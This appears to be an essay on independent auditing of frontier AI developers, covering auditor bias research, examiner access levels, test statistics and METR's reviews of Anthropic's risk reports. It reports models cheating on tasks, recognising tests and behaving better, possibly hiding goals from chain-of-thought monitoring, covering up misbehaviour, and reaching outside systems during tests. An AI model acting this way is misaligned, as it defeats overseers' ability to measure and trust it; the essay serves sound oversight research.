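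This is a hypothesis about how such failures happen. The article does not test it directly but draws on a large body of psychological research. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, often while believing they are being fair. An auditor who objects will also upset colleagues and clients this week, while one who stays silent may not be exposed for years, if ever. In the model, the auditor would simply compare these two expected losses, but people feel the immediate one more strongly.

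The article also explains why a large firm may be less independent than its size suggests. Losing one client does little harm to a firm with thousands, but it may badly damage the career of the partner in charge of that client. Even at a company as large as Accenture, a manager at Faculty whose promotion depended on the Anthropic contract would have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not reliably prevent bias. The article cites research in which advisers gave more biased advice when they knew their audience had been told about the conflict, perhaps because the disclosure made them feel freer to exaggerate. The audience also had trouble correcting for the bias.

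Moore and colleagues wanted companies to hire an audit firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, and then change firms. Companies could not dismiss the firm during the term, which would bring d close to zero for that period. They also wanted to ban auditors from taking jobs with their clients and to make them produce their own assessments instead of approving the client's. They described an alternative in which companies insure themselves against lawsuits over false accounts and the insurer hires the auditor. The insurer would have to pay for a false clean report, so it would want an accurate one.

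They admitted that the evidence on changing audit firms was mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the company. They had only indirect evidence that a client's power to fire its auditor made audits worse. The Gujarat trial later made that claim more credible, though it changed too many things at once to prove it.

### Bias in the laboratory

Three of the same researchers then ran experiments to look for unnoticed bias. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave five hypothetical cases to 139 professional auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms. The accounting rules gave no clear answer in any of them. Some auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the others read that an outside investor had.

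Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure, since they had no real client and no income at stake. They were also unusually alert to the risk of bias, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

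There was no neutral group, so the gap may come partly from extra suspicion among auditors on the investor's side. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also favoured the company that had hired them, but not by enough to rule out chance. Years of experience made no difference. Working out their own figure before seeing the company's did not help either, which is weak evidence against the idea that independent assessments would protect auditors from bias.

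The other two experiments used members of the public, 112 in each. In each group of four, two people negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent who advised them on its value. Afterwards the agents wrote down an estimate that the negotiators would never see. The researchers asked the agents to be impartial and paid them extra if they came close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

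The agents could not put their roles aside. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though all had read the same information. Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their negotiator's profits and some hoped for further business, but these differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too.

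The agents suspected they were biased but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the last experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25 per cent were right.

That experiment also varied how well the agents knew the people they advised. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The researchers expected closer contact to increase the bias, but found no significant effect. Because the closest contact was a few minutes of conversation, the result is weak evidence about examiners who have known a developer's staff for years. The finding on pay is also uncertain, because each experiment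 had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and condition, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

It is less clear how far these results apply to auditors whose only task is to judge. The agents had first advised one side of a negotiation as its advocates, and some may have wanted their private estimates to match what they had just said in public. An evaluator who only tests a model has never had to argue for the developer. But the experiments suggest that a flat fee and a bonus for accuracy may not be enough to make someone impartial once they have taken a side.

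The results from Gujarat look more hopeful, probably because the problem there was different. Many of the pollution auditors seem to have known that their numbers were invented, and people who know they are cheating may stop if they are more likely to be caught. An examiner who sincerely misreads ambiguous evidence hasn't chosen to cheat, so the fear of being checked would do less to prevent the mistake. More frequent checks might still help by correcting it.

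### Auditors who have been to the factory before

Western brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for dangerous or illegal working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied the records of nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, according to a later summary (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021).

Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, as the Gujarat results would suggest. They also found fewer when individual auditors on the team had audited the factory before, according to an abstract of the study (Toffel 2015). Factories may have fixed problems between visits, but if that were the whole explanation, new auditors should also have found fewer violations at factories that had been audited before. Familiarity is therefore a plausible cause,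 though the study analysed existing records and did not assign auditors at random.

Teams with less training or experience also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier version of the study, describes the audits by all-male teams as more lax. Women may have changed how the teams worked, or companies may have sent mixed teams to factories that differed in some way the records did not capture. Who is on the team seems to affect what an audit finds, so a developer that approves the individual members of an evaluation team has some influence over the findings.

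According to these results, the best examiner would have long experience of the work and little history with the company. This combination is easy to arrange when there are thousands of factories and many auditors. It is harder in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, so evaluators will usually gain experience by returning to the same companies.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat researchers warned that their findings might not hold in other industries. The first difficulty in AI is the lack of anything equivalent to an emission standard. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, and the law set a limit for each. A reviewer of an AI developer's risk report has to judge whether a large body of evidence supports a claim such as "the risk is low", and two honest examiners can disagree. Even an accident may not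 settle who was right. If an examiner puts the chance of a serious incident at 3 per cent and one then happens, the examiner may have been wrong, dishonest or unlucky. A false clean report is therefore much harder to expose, which keeps q low, and the ambiguity leaves more room for the bias that the laboratory experiments found.

Back-checks are also much more expensive for AI models than they were in Gujarat, where collecting and analysing the samples for a plant's audit cost about 20,000 rupees, or $400. To repeat the examination of an unreleased model, a second team would need the developer's consent, the same confidential access and perhaps weeks of work, and the developer might have changed the model in the meantime. The Gujarat back-checks were unannounced, which mattered because plants knew when the regular auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A developer that has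 to set up accounts and access for a second team will know that a check is under way.

Partial back-checks are more realistic. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests or reread a sample of the records the evaluator relied on. Epoch AI did something similar when it ran its own test of OpenAI's o3. Back-checks can catch invented or careless measurements, but they are much less useful for judging whether the examiner drew the right conclusion from the measurements.

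Random assignment requires enough qualified examiners to choose from. Dozens of audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial and offered to do more audits than the scheme needed. AI evaluators are few and often specialised, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's computer security. If a body drew at random from the two or three groups able to do a particular job, the developer at least couldn't pick the most lenient one.

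Finding somebody to check the examiners would be harder in AI development than it was in Gujarat. The engineering colleges that checked the auditors there were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they were not competing with the auditors for this work. Most people who could check METR's work are its collaborators, its competitors or the developers it examines.

Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. This applies to AI developers, since an outsider may need weeks just to understand their internal systems. But longer assignments also give examiners time to grow familiar with the company, and the supply-chain study associated such familiarity with fewer reported violations.

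The most important difference may be that for AI examiners V includes the value of access as well as fees. With the same invented numbers, an unpaid examiner that valued continued access to a developer at $2 million would be as tempted as one that earned $2 million from it. Paying examiners from a central pool would not remove this temptation, because the developer could still refuse to let them back in. A right of access that the developer could not withdraw would come closer to what random assignment achieved in Gujarat.

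Someone also has to act on honest reports. In Gujarat the regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to face this penalty. A developer that volunteers for a review can usually ignore the findings if it can tolerate the bad publicity. Making examiners more honest might then change developers' behavior as little as it changed that of the Gujarat plants only slightly over the pollution limit.

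## What examiners are allowed to see

An honest examiner can still reach the wrong verdict if the developer shows it too little. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* when, as far as the public knew, outside testers of closed models could do little more than enter questions and read the answers. They called this level of access black-box. With white-box access, an examiner can also inspect and alter the model itself. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

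Developers have since given outsiders more access, most of it outside-the-box. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by the spring of that year METR had used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received confidential information about how the companies used them. Goodfire has agreed to analyse OpenAI's models during training, which is a step towards white-box access.

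### Testing a model from outside

Anyone with an account can test a public product and learn how it treats ordinary users. But the product usually combines a model with filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a request for help with a weapon fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. Testing the public product also comes too late to catch dangers that arise before release, while only the developer's staff are using the model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous at that stage.

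A version with the safeguards removed shows an examiner what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Someone who stole the model would not keep the filters, and a persistent user might get around them. Testing both versions also shows how much the developer relies on its safeguards. If the unprotected model gives expert help with a cyberattack and the protected one gives none, only the safeguards are preventing that help, so the examiner should test them hardest.

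Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers often hide the raw version from users. An examiner who can read it has a better chance of telling whether the model made a mistake or deliberately took a forbidden shortcut. But the written reasoning may leave out things that affected the answer. If a developer penalizes a model in training for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing about them and still act on them. An examiner therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model to judge how far to trust its written reasoning.

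### Looking inside the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input. An examiner with access to both can do three things that are impossible without that access.

Examiners who have the model's weights can attack it more efficiently. A program can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would change the output, which makes finding inputs that defeat the safeguards much less a matter of guesswork. A model that withstands an attacker with full access will probably also withstand one with less. Examiners can also look for patterns of activity that correspond to information the model holds or to what it is doing, a field called interpretability. Such patterns might reveal, for instance, that a model has detected a test even when its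 output doesn't mention it.

The third is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally display. For example, fine-tuning may draw detailed answers about pathogens from a model that normally refuses to discuss them. When METR's predecessor examined GPT-4 before its release, it didn't fine-tune the model or test the final version. It would have needed to do both to judge the model's riskiest abilities reliably.

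Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer, so developers guard the weights closely. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. The examiner sends analyses to run on the developer's computers and receives the results, but cannot copy the weights. They say this permits every technique that full white-box access does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler method, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit and has its own advantages: it carries less risk than stronger forms of access, works whatever the model's internal design, and lets an auditor easily repeat a query. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on its draft AI law, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs,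 than direct access to its source code. Google had a point about source code, which reveals very little about a model's behaviour because that depends mainly on the weights. But this doesn't justify withholding the weights, the training data or the records of what the model has done.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which is no longer a safe assumption.

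### Records, documents and staff

Training records show what data a model learned from and what behaviour training rewarded, which can help explain why the model misbehaves. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that outside investigators try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR said that investigators would need to run the models involved themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

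Training records can also show whether a good test result can be trusted. The FrontierMath dispute raised the worry that a developer who had seen a test could train its model on it. This can also happen by accident if test questions end up in the training data. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on the danger that training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. An examiner who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell whether the developer removed a bad behavior or taught the model to hide it.

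Logs of internal use record what a model did when employees gave it real work. An examiner can use them to check how often the model exceeded its instructions, whether the developer noticed and how the developer responded. The logs also cover situations that no tester thought of.

Examiners can use internal documents to check what the developer already knew and whether its public argument follows from the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in 2025, it used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic later let METR (2026) read its full sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, including the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version.

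In another review, METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 claims about how far AI was automating its research. The public report summarised results from an internal survey of model use and from monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, but it left out much of the supporting evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence during other work with Anthropic. An examiner that hadn't worked with the company before might not have known to ask for it.

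Staff can explain how the company works in practice. A written policy may require a safety review before every launch, but only the people involved may know that the last review took 20 minutes. Staff can also point out documents that an examiner would not have thought to request. They may be less frank if a manager is listening. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews.

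### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose an examiner runs a model 1,000 times and never sees it try to disable the software that monitors it. If the true rate of this behaviour is p, the chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that 1,000 independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

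(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The examiner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. For large numbers of tests, dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same answer.

A rate of 3 in 1,000 still allows about 3,000 cases in a million runs, and agents at a large company could easily complete a million runs. Much lower rates would also produce many cases, and 1,000 tests would probably miss them:

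| True rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show nothing | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the examiner would need about three million independent tests with no misbehavior. Running 20 scenarios 50 times each gives 1,000 results but covers only 20 situations, and the model may misbehave only in situations the examiner hasn't tried.

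Logs can help because the developer has already done the runs. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, a million logged runs should contain about ten cases. Nobody can read a million logs, so developers use software, often another AI model, to flag suspicious ones. Even if the software caught only half the cases, it would have more than a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one. But an examiner who sees no flags needs to know how many cases the software misses. A model that misbehaves may also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record it as critical to security and protect them accordingly.

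Training records can give an examiner reason to expect a behaviour that no test has produced. If an examiner finds that training repeatedly rewarded a model for getting around a restriction, it can design tests around that restriction. Those tests are much more likely to find a problem than another thousand general ones.

The calculation fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests, always behaves well in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Only about 100 of the 1,000 tests are then informative, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 cases in a million runs. If the model recognises every test, the examiner can't set any bound, however many tests it runs. In practice the examiner doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so it can't simply correct the figure.

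Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning does not solve this. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them just as well and write about it less. Its test results deserve more trust in the first case than in the second.

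### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

For an evaluation published in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It told METR about internal incidents involving the model and shared some of its own test scores. METR could test the model directly mostly through black-box access, supplemented by the chain of thought and OpenAI's account of events inside the company.

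METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the correct answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

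METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on the scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR was relying in part on measurements by the company it was examining.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But if later models misbehaved less, the access METR had been given would not show whether they had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that which explanation was right would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

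METR's post gives no length for the evaluation, but published figures for other evaluations suggest that time is often short. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and checked only some of them. METR had about three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

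Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for examining most serious risks, and the voluntary standard AEF-1 gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. Most of the periods that miclchen lists for recent models are much shorter, though the list may not be representative, since many developers publish no figure. An examiner with three days can do little more than run prepared tests and has hardly any time to follow up a strange result.

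### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. The table is based on a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

| Tier | Access | Exclusions | Right to publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly defined investigation needs | None specified | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than the first | None specified | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | Nobody named |
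| Third | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the second tier | Six METR employees |

The report did not assign Faculty to a tier. Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and rights to publish.

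The tiers give evaluators with the least access the least freedom to publish. An evaluator in the first tier sees only what its narrow task requires, and needs permission to tell the public that the task was too narrow. METR can be open about the limits of its work, and promised to describe them in its report.

The exclusions in the third tier also affect what METR can conclude. METR can study how Anthropic's own staff use Claude, but without customer data it cannot directly check how Claude behaves for the businesses and individuals who use it most. It depends on Anthropic's summaries or its own tests for that. The exclusion of model architecture, a model's internal design, can matter too. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, reading the chain of thought would become a weaker safeguard, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not realise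 this.

### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to compare examinations based on such different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors need more access for higher levels and for audits with a broader scope. That access can include the model's internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance records and staff interviews.

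- AAL-1 was the best that existing practice offered in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
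- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still less for granted when it examines the company's systems and procedures. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any serious deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Logs are a good example of what AAL-4 demands. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might read a selection of logs provided by the developer. A more demanding auditor would search the full set itself. To rule out deception, it would also have to confirm that nobody had deleted or altered any logs, and that the company wasn't running a model on computers the auditor didn't know about. This is probably why the paper includes records of computing power in its list of kinds of access.

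METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks closest to AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied on OpenAI's answers for much of what happened inside the company. METR's later access at Anthropic is more like AAL-2. But the six METR employees can't rule out that Anthropic is hiding something, and nobody yet knows how to enable an outsider to do so.

### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. These reasons justify withholding information from the public more easily than from an examiner bound to confidentiality, and Anthropic does show its evaluators much that it won't publish.

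Clubic reported that Anthropic keeps model architecture from outside evaluators because they may also work for rival companies. An evaluator would remember the design on its next assignment and could pass on a valuable idea without meaning to. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic decides when they do, and an evaluator may not know enough about the design to argue that it matters.

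Security is a stronger reason for caution, since every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another target. Privacy matters too, because customers share medical, legal and business secrets with AI models and never agreed to let an outside examiner read them. A developer could remove names and other identifying details first, but this is hard to do reliably and may remove the context needed to understand what the model did.

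Developers can share sensitive material without handing it over. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms where examiners can work with confidential information but cannot take it away, supported by legal agreements like those auditors sign in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI model summarise material that the company cannot share directly. The AI summary would protect secrets well, but the examiner would have to trust the model to describe the material fairly, and the developer might have built that model.

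### What examiners must do in return

In return for access, examiners have to protect what they learn. METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to restricted within METR. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can use the model or read its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions. METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as an employee letting a revealing event name appear on a meeting-room display or betting on a public prediction market about something they may know from work. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal information.

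The METR team at Anthropic works under binding agreements and separately from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes the team's mistakes harder to catch, because most of the colleagues who would normally check its conclusions cannot read the evidence.

Confidentiality can also make an examiner less outspoken. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. The rule is sensible, since listeners might take such a remark as a hint about secret tests. But METR's staff know more about frontier developers than almost any other outsiders, and the rule limits what they can contribute to public debate.

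Hackers also target examiners. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) said it missed the theft partly because its own tests often use enormous amounts of text, and partly because the free credits had no spending limit.

In May, a different campaign of attacks targeted METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally left an opening that could have let outsiders reach unpublished results, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the problem, and METR paid a reward. METR believes no attacker obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

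METR had described strict protections in February, a month before the first theft. It already held a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at a single point in time. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material put a key on a personal server outside METR's infrastructure, so METR's barriers protected its secrets but not its credits. Developers can reasonably cite such mistakes when they limit access, though they have had security failures too. METR published a detailed account that other examiners can learn from.

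Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with them. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models reached other organisations' real systems during security tests that Anthropic ran with outside partners. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic later resumed outside testing and imposed security requirements on evaluators. When the developer owns the model and a partner runs the computers and network used for the test, either can assume that the other has sealed off the test. Captain Compliance describes the new approach as several layers of defence, which make a single failure less likely to let a model out.

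After these incidents, METR made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders. Such rules protect the public, but a small nonprofit may struggle to afford the security specialists and other expenses they require. If the rules become too expensive to follow, only large firms may be left to examine developers, and those firms are more likely to have other business with the developers.

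## How a review proceeds, from the first documents to the verdict

Once a developer has granted access, the examiner must reach a verdict from documents, test results and staff's answers. METR has done this for risk reports and after incidents, and it described the steps of its early reviews of Anthropic in some detail.

### From the first draft to the follow-up questions

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage as practice for rules it might later impose on itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage.

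According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August, when a small METR team received a draft of the risk report that included the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. The team could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also supplied a draft of its own internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, had not crossed a capability threshold.

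METR first restated Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It had also made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Restating the argument makes it easier to see which claims the rest depends on. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, for instance, a clean monitoring record would be much weaker evidence against sabotage.

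METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its verdict would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. With the last few items, METR was in effect asking whether Anthropic was holding back anything a researcher would consider essential. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

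A false answer could have undermined the whole review, so METR looked for ways to catch one. It asked Anthropic to show the company's answers to employees, who might notice mistakes. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no major inconsistencies with the company's. One interview can't confirm much, but employees who know that an outsider may question them have a reason to answer the checklist carefully.

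The follow-up questions achieved more. METR asked for details on five points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether training could have taught the model to keep certain thoughts out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have trusted the chain of thought more than the evidence justified.

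### How METR graded the claims

METR graded each important claim on two scales. Adequacy of information measures whether the company presents its evidence clearly and whether it could easily resolve any ambiguity by sharing a little more. Analytical rigour measures whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. METR then stated separately whether it agreed with each claim.

Each scale has three grades. The best, "sufficient", means METR found no issues or only minor ones. The middle grade means at least one issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion. The worst, "critical", means an issue is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with that conclusion.

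METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything about them. METR also thought the model might recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. METR still considered serious harm unlikely, because Opus 4 was not very capable.

The process took about ten weeks, during which both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic improved its report in response to METR's criticism.

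### The four reviews

METR published three more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the following year. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took about a month. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the risk that AI might take over research and development, and took about nine weeks.

The fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter and relied only on the internal version of the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised the outcome in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

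| Date | Question | Material METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Is the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed, with three significant issues |
| 12 March 2026 | Is the same risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6? | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests |
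| 8 May 2026 | Is it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causes a catastrophe by automating research? | Confidential supplement on a staff survey and internal monitoring, further answers, material from the March review | Agreed because of other evidence; the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Is the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings low? | Internal version of the report only | Risk low, methodology questioned (thezvi's summary) |

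Some of METR's objections may have influenced Anthropic's later reports. METR complained in October 2025, and again in March 2026, that Anthropic took too little account of models recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists, among the limitations of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

None of the four reviews covers biological weapons. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it acknowledged that it lacks expertise in those fields. SecureBio's review of the corresponding chapter in the August report is meant to cover this subject.

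### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied heavily on one small survey in both reports that METR reviewed in spring 2026. Most of its tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 could not do, so Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

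METR pointed out in its March review that five employees had first given a different answer. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. According to the review, all five changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, but treated this as a minor issue.

For the May review, METR obtained the survey questions and found more problems. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so someone who saw a 45 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 1 per cent chance. Anthropic had also labelled one table as covering capabilities it did not expect to see, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. And it had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more danger. Employees can misread a question in either direction, so correcting only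 the alarming mistakes will make the result too reassuring.

METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", explaining that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called this a significant issue. One missing answer out of 16 would not have changed the overall result much, but METR had repeated the mistake in its own March review. It found the error only when it re-examined the survey with better material during a second review.

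### Criticising a case and building one

An examiner can judge a company's argument without finding out whether the conclusion is true. In May METR judged Anthropic's argument and also did some checking of the conclusion. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests supported the conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

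An examiner needs less access to criticise a company's case than to build one, because a careful reader can often find gaps in an argument from the text alone. But the company has chosen the evidence, so the examiner may never learn of a dangerous result that it left out, deliberately or not. An examiner who builds a case chooses what to measure and gathers the data, which also takes more time and staff.

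METR's March review shows how a small amount of independent evidence can help. While measuring the time horizons of Anthropic's models, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed both its software and its way of looking for cheating. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. The cheating was one reason METR suspected that the model might also misbehave in ways that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

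The absence of bad news is weaker evidence, and how much it is worth depends on how likely people are to notice an incident. Take an examiner who starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that a model is dangerous, and who thinks that a dangerous model would cause a noticeable incident within a few weeks 40 per cent of the time. If those weeks pass quietly, the suspicion should fall to about 3 per cent:

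(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03

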